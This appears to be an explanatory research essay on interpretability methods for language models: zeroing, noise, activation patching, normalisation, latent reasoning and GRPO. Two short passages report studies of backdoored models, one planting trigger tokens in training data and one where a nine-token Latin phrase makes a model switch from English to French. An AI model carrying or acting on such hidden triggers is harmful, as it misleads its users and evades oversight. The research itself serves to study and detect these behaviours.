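# Language models with corrupted internal representations: does magnitude or content matter, and what does reinforcement learning change?

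## What is an internal representation, and what does it mean to corrupt one?

A large language model takes in text and returns probabilities for what comes next. In between, it does arithmetic on lists of numbers called vectors, which are its internal representations. Users don't normally see these vectors, but anyone who can run the model on their own machine can corrupt one by pausing the computation, overwriting the vector, and letting the rest run with the new value. If the answers stay the same, the model either didn't need the information that was destroyed or had a copy of it elsewhere. If the answers get much worse, the model needed something about that vector, but finding out what takes further work.

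Most researchers who corrupt representations want to find the part of a model responsible for a behaviour, such as the layer that retrieves a fact. Corruption can also help show which properties of a vector the model depends on: its length, its direction, or the information it carries about the current text. The same method can help test whether reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, changes this.

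### One token's path through a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its steps in order. Given the prompt "The Colosseum is in", the model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then looks up a vector for each token, called an embedding, in a table with one row per vocabulary entry. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and has 32 layers.

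The embedding of "in" is the starting value of a running sum at that position, and every layer adds to that sum. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the sum the residual stream. The stream does no processing itself, so whatever one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them cancels it. A hidden state is the value of the sum at one position after one layer.

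Each layer contains two blocks, attention and a feed-forward network (usually called an MLP). Before each block, the model normalises a copy of the hidden state, which roughly means rescaling the copy to a standard length. The residual stream itself keeps its length. This normalisation matters a good deal for the effect of zeros.

Attention moves information between positions. It consists of several heads working in parallel. At the position of "in", a head multiplies the normalised hidden state by a learned matrix to get a query, q. At that position and every earlier one, it uses two more learned matrices to get a key, k, and a value, v. Then it computes

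weight on position j = softmax( q · k_j / √d ), and output = Σ_j weight_j × v_j,

where d is the length of the list of numbers in a key, and softmax turns any set of scores into positive weights that add up to one. So the key settles how much a position contributes, and the value settles what it contributes. The head maps its output back to full width and adds it to the residual stream at "in". This is how "Colosseum" can influence a prediction that the model makes two tokens later. Information flows only forward, from earlier positions to later ones, so the last position is the only one with access to the whole prompt.

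The keys and values of earlier tokens stay the same while the model writes new tokens, so the software stores them in what is called the KV cache instead of recomputing them.

The MLP works on one position at a time. It expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers (typically four times as long, by Elhage and colleagues' account), applies a simple non-linear function to each, shrinks the list back to the original width and adds the result to the stream. After the last layer, a final matrix turns the hidden state at "in" into one score per vocabulary entry, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. "Rome" should get a high one. The final hidden state, before its last normalisation, is then nothing more than

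embedding + all attention outputs + all MLP outputs.

### Magnitude, direction and content

You can draw a vector of two numbers as an arrow. The vector (3, 4) goes three steps right and four up. Its magnitude, or norm, is its length, √(3² + 4²) = 5. Dividing the vector by that length gives its direction, (0.6, 0.8). The vector (6, 8) has the same direction and twice the magnitude, while (−4, 3) has the same magnitude as (3, 4) but points at a right angle to it.

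The arithmetic is the same with 4,096 numbers. But in that many dimensions, unlike in a flat drawing, a random direction is almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√4096, or 1/64. A random vector of the same length therefore preserves almost nothing of the original's direction.

Content is the information that varies with the input, so you can't see it by looking at a single vector. Suppose a model held (3, 4) at some place for every prompt, including the Colosseum prompt. That vector would have a length and a direction but no content, because nobody could work out from it which building the prompt mentioned. Later layers might still break if it were missing, since a model can need a vector to point a certain way even when the vector carries no information about the input.

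### Ways to corrupt a vector

Six kinds of damage recur in the research. In the table the real vector is (3, 4), and the replacement values are made up.

| Corruption | What (3, 4) might become | What survives |
|---|---|---|
| Zeroing | (0, 0) | Only the slot survives; length, direction and content all go. |
| Added noise | (3.4, 3.7) | A part of everything survives, and more of it the weaker the noise. |
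| Norm-matched noise | (−4, 3) | The length survives, and nothing else does. |
| Fixed substitute | (2, 4), whatever the input | A substitute made by averaging keeps what the real vectors have in common. |
| Swap | (5, 1), taken from another prompt | The look of a real vector survives, but with another input's content. |
| Removal | no vector | Not even the slot survives. |

Researchers usually call such damage ablation. Most papers call the swap listed in the table "activation patching" or "resample ablation". *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example. The experimenter runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its vectors, then runs it on "The Colosseum is in" but overwrites a chosen vector with the one saved at the same place. If the score for "Paris" rises and the score for "Rome" falls, the vector held something about the landmark.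 Both prompts are in English and ask for a location, so the swap preserves that information. Zeroing the vector would destroy the information about the landmark, the language and the task together, so the experimenter could not tell from a drop in performance which part had mattered.

Averaging and swapping both delete the information that varies across a set of inputs and keep whatever is constant across it, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. But an average is a single vector that may not resemble any real one, while a swap uses real vectors, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) advises averaging the effects of many swaps before interpreting them. Averaging also tends to shorten vectors. For example, the mean of (3, 4) and (−3, 4) is (0, 4), which has length 4 although both originals have length 5. It therefore matters which length "norm-matched" noise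 is matched to. Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, a study of a chess-playing model, rescales the noise to the length of an average vector, not the length of each vector it replaces.

How much information added noise destroys depends on its strength. Heimersheim and Nanda report that in a well-known experiment on factual recall, slightly weaker noise would have let the model recover the right answer. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish total from partial ablation. An ablation is total if the replacement is statistically independent of the input, as it is with zeros, an average or a vector from a randomly drawn input. It is partial if the replacement still depends on the input, as it does when noise is added to the real vector.

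Total ablation can give misleading results, because replacing an activation can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson distinguish. It can delete information that the model needed, or it can "spoof" the later layers by inserting something that makes the model process the input as if it were a different input, or one unlike anything in its training. Only harm from deletion is evidence that the model relied on the content. Replacing an activation with zeros may cause a lot of spoofing. Heimersheim and Nanda remark that an activation of zero has no special meaning to a model, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of the field, warns that zeroing can cause disruptions that never arise when the model runs normally.

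Removing positions also shortens the sequence. Kshirsagar therefore runs the removal twice, once without filling the gaps and once with the embedding of a padding token in each gap to restore the original length.

### Places to do it

The same corruption can do very different things depending on where it lands. Experiments in this area target four places.

- A component's output, meaning what one attention head or one MLP is about to add to the residual stream. Zeroing it is mild in a sense: the component adds nothing, and the rest of the sum stays.
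- The residual stream. Zeroing a hidden state here wipes out the embedding and everything that all earlier layers added at that position.
- The KV cache. The damage hits only what later tokens can gather from earlier ones.
- A latent thought, a vector that some models feed back into themselves in place of a written word.

All four differ from feeding a model bad text. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, put typos, random words and shuffled passages into prompts and followed the effects through the hidden states of GPT-2, a small, much-studied model from 2019. The model still computed every vector from text, whereas overwriting a vector can produce a state that no text would. Corrupted weights are a different problem because they alter the computation for every input. Corrupted training data is also different. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, planted trigger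 tokens in training examples and got a model that behaves badly when those tokens appear, even though its activations are intact. Findings about one of these problems can't be assumed to hold for the others.

### Latent thoughts

Many models write out their working before they answer, a practice known as chain-of-thought. At each step the last hidden state yields one word, and the model continues from that word. If the hidden state represented a near tie between two next steps, the written word shows only the winner. (The loss is not complete, since later positions can still attend to the keys and values stored at that step.)

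*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) presents Coconut, a method that lets a model reason without generating a word at each step. A special marker after the question starts the process. The model then uses its last hidden state directly as the input at the next position, in place of a word's embedding. It repeats this a fixed number of times before a second marker returns it to ordinary text. The hidden state has already passed through the model's final normalisation, which keeps its magnitude from being too large for an input.

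Coconut's training starts with written reasoning and removes it in stages. At stage k, k × c latent thoughts replace the first k written steps, where c is one or two. The training signal comes only from the remaining words, so a latent thought has to help predict what follows but need not summarise the step it replaced. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) contrasts this with CODI, a 2025 method that trains the model's latent vectors to match, at specific reasoning steps, the hidden states of a teacher that reasons in words.

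The hope is that the vectors work as a scratchpad, where the model keeps intermediate results and perhaps several options at once. Hao and colleagues offer some evidence from ProsQA, a set of puzzles about made-up categories in which the model has to find a path through a graph. When they made the model switch back to words after one thought, it spread its probability over several possible next steps, with 0.33 on the most likely, "lempus". After two thoughts, it put 0.87 on "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. They interpret this as a breadth-first search, in which the model keeps several paths open before it settles on one.

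On ProsQA, the task that suggested a search, most of Coconut's accuracy gain came from the training schedule or the extra positions, not from the content of the vectors. A GPT-2 model with Coconut reached 97.0%, against 77.5% with written reasoning. Hao and colleagues also trained a version with the same stages but a learned "pause" token in place of each thought, so that the input at those positions was identical for every question. It reached 96.6%. The thoughts helped more on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems, where accuracy was 34.1% with Coconut, 24.1% with pause tokens and 42.9% with written reasoning. Kshirsagar writes that the field has largely assumed that latent thoughts work as a scratchpad, and later experiments found some models that don't use them.

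### Training by imitation and training by reward

Coconut's training stages are a form of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability the model gives to each next word of an example answer. The model learns to copy the examples, and no one checks answers it generates itself.

Reinforcement learning samples answers from the model, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. When a program can do the scoring, the rewards are called verifiable. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) uses the simplest version, a reward of 1 if the final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. For a chess model, the program can check whether a move is legal.

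The algorithm that matters most here is GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it, at that time with a second trained model as the scorer. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and gives each answer i an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the model answers a question four times and only the first answer is right. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. (Some software divides by three instead of four when computing the standard deviation, which gives +1.5 and −0.5; *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice among the factors that affect the estimate.) With two right and two wrong, the advantages are +1 and −1. A right answer therefore gets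 a larger advantage when it is the only one, a bias that *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) traces to the division by the standard deviation. If all four answers are right or all four are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards.

The update then makes every token in an answer more likely if the answer's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. A clipping rule limits the size of a single update, and a penalty keeps the model close to a frozen reference copy, often the SFT model it started from.

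A latent thought has no probability for reinforcement learning to raise or lower, because the model doesn't sample it from a list of options. Kshirsagar notes that in the chess model, the update acts directly only on the words that come after the thoughts. The thoughts can still change, because the same weights produce both the thoughts and the words. But the reward is the same whether the model uses its thoughts or finds the legal move without them.

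## How can an experiment tell reliance on magnitude from reliance on content?

To separate reliance on magnitude from reliance on content, an experiment needs to compare corruptions that destroy different properties of a vector. Zeroing a vector destroys its length, direction and content together, so a drop in accuracy could come from losing any of them.

A model can depend on a vector in four ways. It may only need something to occupy the position, since an extra position allows extra computation whatever the vector contains. It may also need the vector to have about the usual length, to point roughly where real vectors at that place point whatever the input, or to carry the right content.

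A vector can carry content only through its length and direction. Suppose a model holds (3, 4) at some point in its computation when the prompt mentions the Colosseum and (4, 3) when it mentions the Louvre. Both vectors have length 5 and point up and to the right, so they differ only by a small change in direction. If you replace both with (3.5, 3.5), the later layers get a vector of nearly the usual length and the usual general direction, but with no information about which landmark was mentioned.

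In the table below, "usual direction" means the direction that real vectors at that place share. Rescaling is a corruption that multiplies a vector by a number without changing its direction. Removal is the only corruption that leaves the position empty.

| Corruption | Length | Usual direction | Content | If performance collapses | If performance holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | gone | gone | gone | The model needs at least an occupied position. | It needs nothing from this vector. |
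| Zeroing | gone | gone | gone | It needs more than an occupied position, or the zero does harm of its own. | An occupied position is enough. |
| Norm-matched noise | kept | gone | gone | It needs the usual direction or the content, or the noise does harm of its own. | Any vector of that length will do. |
| Rescaling | changed | kept | kept, unless the length carries it | It needs the usual length. | Length doesn't matter over the range tested. |
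| Fixed substitute (average) | roughly kept | kept | gone | It needs the content, or the average is too unlike a real vector. | It doesn't need the content. |
| Swap | that of a real vector | kept | wrong | It uses the content. | It doesn't use whatever differs between the two inputs. |

The last column applies only to the vector under test, because the model may hold a copy of the same information elsewhere. Most entries for a collapse leave two explanations open, and you need a second corruption to choose between them. For example, if noise ruins the model's performance and an average doesn't, the model needs the usual direction but not the content. If an average does no harm and a swap does, the model can work without the content, but wrong content still makes its output worse.

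Oh, Jwa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compressed Memory*, report a case where zeroing and swapping disagree. They trained a model to read made-up stories in which attention can't reach far enough back to see the event that matters, so the only route for that information is a memory made of summary vectors. Zeroing the memory raised the model's loss by 0.107 nats, which means that the typical probability it gave to the right token fell by about a tenth. Swapping in the memory of a different story changed the loss by 0.0002 nats, with an uncertainty interval that includes zero. From the zeroing result alone, you would think that the model was using its record of the story. The swap suggests that it only needed vectors of the usual kind to be there. (It got about 14% of the tokens right, so it may never have learned to store anything useful.)

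### Turning a vector without changing its length

Norm-matched noise destroys the whole direction at once, but Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) destroyed it gradually in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*.

Their main experiment moves hidden states between two runs of the same model, LLaMA 3.1 8B, on the same grade-school maths question. In one run the prompt asks for step-by-step reasoning, and the model gets 84.6% of questions right. In the other it asks for only the number, and accuracy is 8.7%. They overwrote the hidden state at the last position of the answer-only prompt with the hidden state of one token of the written reasoning, taken from the same layer, and let the model continue. For 99.5% of the questions, at least one of these patches led to the right answer. Each question allowed many attempts, one for every token of the reasoning at every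 second layer, which makes that figure less impressive.

A patch could also work merely because it disturbs the model. Any jolt might stop it from giving a bare number and get it to work through the problem in words. To test this, Mehrafarin and colleagues replaced each patch h with

h′ = |h| · ( α · h/|h| + √(1 − α²) · u ),

where u is a random direction of length 1 at a right angle to h. The number α is the cosine of the angle between the new vector and the old one. At α = 1 nothing changes, and at α = 0 the direction is entirely random. The length stays at |h| throughout, because the two parts are at right angles and their squares, α² and 1 − α², add up to one.

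Take h = (3, 4) and α = 0.6. The length is 5 and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). One direction at a right angle to it is u = (−0.8, 0.6), and √(1 − 0.36) is 0.8. So

h′ = 5 × [ 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) + 0.8 × (−0.8, 0.6) ] = 5 × (−0.28, 0.96) = (−1.4, 4.8).

The new vector still has length √(1.96 + 23.04) = 5, and its cosine with (3, 4) is (−4.2 + 19.2)/25 = 0.6, as intended. In two dimensions, u can only be (−0.8, 0.6) or its opposite, but in 4,096 dimensions there are infinitely many choices, and the experiment draws one at random.

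| α | Angle to the original | Patches that still gave the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 100% |
| 0.75 | 41° | 82.5% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 67.0% |
| 0.25 | 76° | 33.3% |
| 0 | 90° | 20.7% |

The decline is gradual. At α = 0.5, two thirds of the patches still work, although only a quarter of the squared length lies along the original direction.

The 20.7% is a share of about 65,000 patches from 100 questions, not the model's accuracy on maths questions. All of these patches had succeeded before the noise, so the 100% in the top row is true by construction. Mehrafarin and colleagues left out patches that had failed, because noise could have turned some of them into successes by luck. That's a sensible precaution, but it means that the 20.7% can't show whether a random vector is any better than no patch. The model gets some questions right without a patch, and those questions probably account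 for a disproportionate number of the 65,000 patches.

The length was the same in every row, so it can't explain the fall. Mehrafarin and colleagues attribute about a fifth of the effect to disturbance in general and the rest to the content of the hidden state. But rotation destroys the usual direction as well as the content, so the rest may not be due to content alone.

A random vector is unlike any hidden state the model would compute from text. A hidden state from a different question, rescaled to the same length, would have been a better control, because it has the wrong content but still points in a direction typical of the model's hidden states.

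Patches taken from verbs worked 41.8% of the time, compared with 13.2% for patches taken from the numbers that go into a calculation. Both kinds are real hidden states, so the difference suggests that resembling a real hidden state isn't enough for a patch to work. Some of the gap may come from the form of the reply, because verb patches more often made the model write out its working, and replies with written working were more often right.

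### What a probe can establish

You can also leave the vector unchanged and test what can be read from it. A probe is a small classifier that takes a hidden state and predicts a property of the text, such as whether a review is positive. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, trained linear probes on seven models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, using four datasets that cover truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity. They trained one version of each probe on raw hidden states, one on hidden states rescaled to length 1, and one on the length alone.

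Accuracy on the raw states ranged from 57.6% to 92.8%, and rescaling never changed it by more than 0.9 percentage points. Accuracy using the length alone ranged from 45.2% to 57.9%, which is close to guessing. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-70B, accuracy on one dataset was 92.0% with the raw states, 92.5% after rescaling and 45.2% with the length alone.

Uniform lengths don't explain the poor accuracy in Gemma-2-9B. The length gave no better than 51.7% accuracy on any dataset, even though its standard deviation was 53% of the mean at a layer three quarters of the way through. In the other six models, lengths were fairly uniform at that depth, with a standard deviation of 6% to 9% of the mean.

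For these properties, the content is in the direction, but that may not be true of every property. In Llama and Qwen models, Aparin and Gaintseva found that the first token of a prompt can have a far larger norm than the rest, so the norm alone could be enough to identify it. Results from GPT-2 and Pythia models also suggest that Japanese text can be identified from the sizes of the numbers in a hidden state, pooled without regard to their place in the vector. This is limited evidence about norms, because a norm is only one summary of the distribution of those numbers. A linear probe on a single number can only set one cut-off, so a probe on the norm would miss a property that goes with both very large and very small norms.

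A probe may decode a property that doesn't affect the model's output, because training fits the probe to any trace of the property, including a side effect that no later layer uses. To learn whether the model uses the property, you have to change it, leave other properties alone and see whether the output changes.

A probe can also miss information that the model uses. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* examines a model with a planted backdoor that makes it switch from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase. In the middle-to-late layers, probes for French classify the hidden state after the phrase as English, but corrupting that hidden state at any layer stops the switch.

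The length of a hidden state can also affect how well a model predicts text while barely changing a concept-related score. Aparin and Gaintseva studied steering, which means pushing hidden states toward a direction associated with a concept to change what the model writes. They turned each hidden state until its cosine with the concept direction was 0.7, then multiplied its length by a number between 0.9 and 1.2. The concept-related score varied by only about 2.5 points over that range. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, was 263 times its normal value when the length was multiplied by 0.9, 152 times when it was unchanged, and 84 times when it was multiplied by 1.2.

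However, a model with 84 times its normal perplexity is barely working. With gentle steering, to a cosine of 0.1, perplexity stayed between 1.10 and 1.12 times normal across the same changes in length. The experiment shows that length can affect how much damage a large change of direction does, but it gives little reason to think that small changes in length matter to a model in its normal state.

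### Harm from zeroing and the benefit of content

The effect of zeroing a vector is also hard to interpret when the model has learned to expect a vector in that position. Oh and colleagues studied systems that compress a document into vectors and give the language model those vectors instead of the text. In one such system, xRAG, an encoder turns the document into a single vector, and a small network called a projector converts it into an input for the language model.

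They trained one projector on real documents and another on the same vector for every document. They kept the language model fixed. The second projector could still learn to produce a helpful input, perhaps one that makes the model answer briefly, but it couldn't pass on any facts from the document. They then asked 979 questions about scientific papers and scored the answers by F1, which measures word overlap with an accepted answer.

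| Projector's training input | F1 with its vector intact | F1 with its vector zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| Real documents | 19.98 | 6.82 |
| The same constant every time | 12.54 | 6.82 |

The zeroed scores are identical because zeroing leaves the same language model with the same prompt in both cases. Zeroing therefore cost the document system 13.16 points, while real documents beat the constant by 7.43. The other 5.73 points are a gain that a trained vector can deliver with no content at all:

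13.16 = 7.43 + 5.73.

The gap is wider on a stricter score that counts only exact matches. Zeroing lowered the score by 4.29 points, while real content scored 1.16 points higher than the constant. Treating the harm from zeroing as the value of the document's content would therefore overstate that value nearly fourfold.

Swapping in another paper's vector doesn't solve this problem. It lowered the document system's F1 by 12.88 points, almost as much as zeroing the vector did. The system had learned to rely on the content, so the wrong content left it far below the 12.54 that training with a constant could achieve. Zeroing and swapping measure how much a trained model relies on a vector. Measuring how much it gained from the content requires training another model without that content and comparing the two.

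A model can rely on its memory and still do worse than a model trained without one. Oh and colleagues compared nine memory systems with models trained without the memory. On made-up stories, zeroing the memory made four of the nine do worse, but even with their memory intact, those four did worse than the models trained without it. For xRAG, zeroing the memory raised the loss by 6.79 nats, but its loss with the memory intact was 0.93 nats higher than that of a model trained on recent text alone. All four systems were poor at the task, so the result may not carry over to systems that do it well.

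Training can also change how much a model relies on content, so a test that shows little reliance at one stage may show a lot at the next. In another experiment, Oh and colleagues kept the document vectors fixed and trained the language model that receives them. Before this training, the model scored 14.21 F1 with the right paper's vector and 10.90 with another paper's. Training raised the first score to 21.29 and lowered the second to 7.15. An average vector gave 10.30 after training, so wrong content was about three points worse than no content.

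### Vectors that no text would produce

The main objection to all these tests is that a model may fail because the corrupted vector is very unlike those it normally processes, not because it lacks the information the original vector contained. Li and Janson call this problem spoofing.

In most of the backdoor study's experiments, the researchers removed the Latin trigger by replacing its token embeddings with Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from a bell curve. They cite a warning by Zhang and Nanda (2023) that weak noise may let a model recover the right output and that strong noise may disrupt its abilities in general. They wanted their model to write ordinary English without the trigger, but in 6 of 10 test cases under noise it produced degenerate text, such as repeated characters, code fragments and HTML tags.

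So they repeated the main measurements with a gentler corruption, which replaced the trigger's embeddings with those of common English words such as "the" and "of". At each layer, they restored the original hidden state at the last position and measured how much of the switch to French came back. At layers 7, 15 and 31, the results for the two corruptions were within about 3 percentage points of each other. At layer 3, restoring the hidden state brought back 1% of the effect with noise and 47% with common words. Their explanation is that the next few layers still had to gather information from the trigger's positions, where noise had left nothing usable. A researcher with only the noise result would have concluded that the hidden state at layer 3 held almost nothing relevant.

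The objection is much stronger against a collapse than against preserved performance. If a model keeps its accuracy when random vectors replace the real ones, it evidently didn't need the content at that place, since the strangeness of the vectors should only have lowered accuracy. A collapse under noise is ambiguous until a swap or some other realistic replacement also produces a collapse.

Random noise isn't necessarily the harshest test either. Aparin and Gaintseva rotated steered hidden states by a further 0.2 radians (about 11 degrees), keeping their length and their alignment with the concept the same. Perplexity rose by 15% to 21% when they rotated the vectors in random directions, and by 32% to 43% when they rotated them along directions in which hidden states vary a lot. They had only two cases of each kind, but the result makes sense because in a space with thousands of dimensions,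 a random change is mostly along directions that the model may hardly use.

### Designing a better test

To separate the effects of length and content, an experiment must corrupt the same vectors in several ways. Kshirsagar's chess study, for example, tests each model under six conditions. The corruptions should include random vectors of different lengths. If random vectors at half, one and two times the usual length do equal harm, the harm doesn't come from the wrong length. If the harm changes with length while the direction stays random, length plays some part.

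Swaps should come from the same layer and the same kind of position, since typical norms differ between layers and can be very different at the first token. Norm-matched noise should match the norm of each vector it replaces, not that of an average vector.

Everything except the corruption has to stay the same, including settings that seem harmless, such as batch size. When Oh and colleagues had xRAG answer 11,313 trivia questions without a document, switching from one question at a time to batches of four changed 9,905 of the answers and lowered F1 from 43.54 to 19.39. If an experimenter ran the intact model on single questions and the corrupted model on batches, this drop would look like a large effect of corruption.

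The choice of score can matter as much. With batches of four, giving xRAG a passage that belonged to another question, rather than no passage, raised F1 from 19.38 to 24.78 but didn't clearly change the share of replies that contained an accepted answer. The irrelevant passage probably affected how the answers were phrased more than whether they were correct.

Researchers should also compare conditions question by question, because total scores alone don't show how strong the evidence for a difference is. Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 questions right when intact and 60 when corrupted. Corruption might have turned 10 right answers wrong and no wrong answers right. If corruption were harmless, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split as lopsided as 10 to 0 would come up about once in 500 tries. But the same totals would result if corruption had turned 30 right answers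 wrong and 20 wrong answers right, and a split at least that uneven would come up by chance about one time in five.

If the experiment involves training, results also vary by chance between training runs. In a word-prediction test on 67 NASA articles, Oh and colleagues found that real document content lowered the loss by 0.21 nats compared with a constant. When they allowed only for the choice of articles, the interval ran from 0.07 to 0.36. When they also allowed for differences between training runs and for the number of comparisons, it ran from −0.01 to 0.44. The wider interval includes zero, so ten training runs and 67 articles weren't enough to settle whether content helped.

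## Why is a zero vector sometimes worse than noise and sometimes better?

Whether zeros or noise do more damage depends on what the model does with the vector next. If it adds the vector to a running sum, a zero vector adds nothing while noise adds an error, so the zero vector does less damage. If it normalises the vector first, or if later layers depend on a fixed value in that position, the zero vector can do more damage. Most of this follows from the transformer's formulas. The exception is a handful of very large values in the hidden states of many models, which researchers found by measurement.

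### Normalisation removes length but can't repair a zero

Llama and Qwen models normalise hidden states with RMSNorm, a method from Zhang and Sennrich's *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). It turns each number x_i of a vector x into

y_i = g_i × x_i / √( mean(x²) + ε ),

where mean(x²) is the average of the squared numbers and g_i is a gain that the model learns for each place in the vector. The original formula had no ε. Programmers add this small constant so that the software never divides by zero, and the code in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks* (2026) sets it to 0.000001 by default.

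If the input vector is (2, −2, 2, −2) and every gain is 1, the mean of the squares is 4 and its root is 2, so the output is (1, −1, 1, −1). The table shows what happens as the input shrinks.

| Input | Divisor | Output |
|---|---|---|
| (2, −2, 2, −2) | 2.0000 | (1.000, −1.000, 1.000, −1.000) |
| The same × 0.01 | 0.0200 | (0.999, −0.999, 0.999, −0.999) |
| The same × 0.001 | 0.0022 | (0.894, −0.894, 0.894, −0.894) |
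| The same × 0.0001 | 0.0010 | (0.196, −0.196, 0.196, −0.196) |
| (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0.0010 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

Making the vector a hundred times shorter changes the normalised output by about 0.1%. Without ε, the output would not change at all, as Zhang and Sennrich show. Attention blocks and MLPs take only this normalised copy as input, so the length of the hidden state hardly affects them unless it is tiny.

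*Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) describes the same fact geometrically. The output of RMSNorm always lies on an ellipsoid, a stretched sphere, whose shape depends only on the gains. Random noise lands on that surface whether it has half, one or two times the usual length. It just lands at the wrong point. An exact zero lands at the centre, where no ordinary hidden state ever ends up. (GPT-2 uses an older method, LayerNorm, which also subtracts the mean and adds a learned bias, so a zero comes out as the bias.)

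### Length still counts in the residual stream

Length does matter when the model adds a block's output to the original hidden state. Suppose the next block responds to (2, −2, 2, −2) by adding (1, 1, 1, 1). The sum is (3, −1, 3, −1), which has a cosine of 0.89 with the original vector. If the original is shrunk by a factor of 100, the block gets almost the same input and adds almost the same output, but the sum is (1.02, 0.98, 1.02, 0.98), with a cosine of only 0.02. Every later block then gets a hidden state that retains almost none of the original direction.

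The same added noise also changes the direction of a longer vector less. Noise of length 1 at a right angle turns a vector of length 4 by 14 degrees and a vector of length 40 by 1.4 degrees.

This may bear on Aparin and Gaintseva's steering experiment, in which lengthening strongly rotated hidden states lowered perplexity. They suggest that a longer vector leaves more capacity for information other than the steered concept. Another possible reason is that later blocks respond to an unusual direction by adding unhelpful vectors, which matter less next to a longer hidden state, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

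If a model breaks when you zero a vector, that doesn't show that its accuracy depends gradually on the vector's magnitude. To test for that, you would have to shrink the real vector in steps, for example to a half, a tenth and a hundredth of its usual length. A steady fall in accuracy would show gradual dependence, but if accuracy holds at a hundredth and collapses only at exact zero, the missing direction is the more likely cause.

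### A zero input embedding

In a Llama-style model, which has no bias terms, a zero embedding stays zero after the first normalisation, and so do the query, key and value computed from it. A zero query scores zero against every key, so softmax gives all positions equal weight and the attention block returns the plain average of their values. Because the embedding is zero, this average becomes the entire hidden state. The next normalisation scales it up to the usual size, so from the first MLP onwards the position holds a full-sized vector made from an average of the preceding text.

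A noise embedding has a normal magnitude and a direction from the start, much like the embedding of a word the model has never learned. The formulas don't settle whether zero or noise does more damage in the middle of a text. But at the first position, attention has no earlier positions to average, so a zero vector stays zero through every layer. That could do serious damage, because many models store something important at the first position.

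Zeroing a latent thought is like zeroing a word's embedding, since the model takes the thought as input in the embedding's place. The collapse Kshirsagar found in the chess model with zeroed thoughts may therefore have more to do with a missing direction than with a wrong length. The problem is milder in models built on GPT-2, because GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each embedding, so the hidden state isn't zero even when the embedding is.

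### A zero component output

Zeroing the output of an attention block or MLP only removes its contribution from the residual stream. Replacing the output with noise of the same length also adds an error that stays in the stream, so zeroing should usually do less damage. Zeroing can still do harm if later layers rely on a part of the output that is the same for every input. In that case, replacing the output with its average would do less damage than zeroing, because the average keeps that part.

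Models can often do without the contribution of a single component. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (Roll, Kries and colleagues, 2026) zeroed whole weight matrices and checked the models' text for symptoms of aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. In a follow-up test on a 7-billion-parameter model, damage to a single layer caused no detectable symptoms. Models with about 1 billion parameters were much easier to disrupt.

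Zeroing any of the three matrices in an MLP block makes the block's output zero, and so does zeroing the value or output matrix in an attention block. But zeroing the query or key matrix makes all the attention scores equal, so the block outputs an average over the whole text. Roll and colleagues found that damaging queries had effects similar to damaging keys, and that damaging values had effects similar to damaging outputs. This grouping fits the arithmetic, though they present it as speculative.

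### A zero key and value

A zeroed key in the KV cache still receives attention, unlike a deleted one. Its score is zero, and softmax raises e to the power of each score, so the key contributes e⁰ = 1 to the softmax denominator.

Suppose the token that a head needs has a key with a score of 5, and the nine other keys are zero. The needed key counts as e⁵, or about 148, so its share of the attention is

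148 / (148 + 9) ≈ 94%.

If the other values are zero too, the head's output is 94% of the right value vector, so it has the right direction but is slightly too short. It would take 148 zero keys to reduce that share to 50%.

Now suppose that one of the other keys is random and happens to score 12.5. It counts as e^12.5, or about 268,000, and the needed key keeps

148 / (148 + 268,000) ≈ 0.06%.

Nearly all of the output now comes from the random key's value vector. Zero keys dilute attention, and large random keys capture it.

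The random key has to be large, though. Take a head with 128 numbers per key, and say that the needed key has a cosine of 0.5 with the query. A random key of the same length would typically score about 0.9 above or below zero, because random directions are nearly perpendicular to the query. Nine such keys would leave the needed one with about 92% of the attention, hardly less than nine zeros would. For a typical random key to score 12.5 it would have to be about 14 times as long. (The random keys' values do add some noise, which zero values don't.)

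Zero keys can also take most of the attention instead of just diluting it. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, observed that many scores between ordinary tokens in LLaMA2-7B are negative. If the needed key has a score of −3, a single zero key, which scores 0, takes 95% of the attention that the two share. How harmful zeros are in a cache therefore depends on the model's scores, and only experiments on real caches can determine it.

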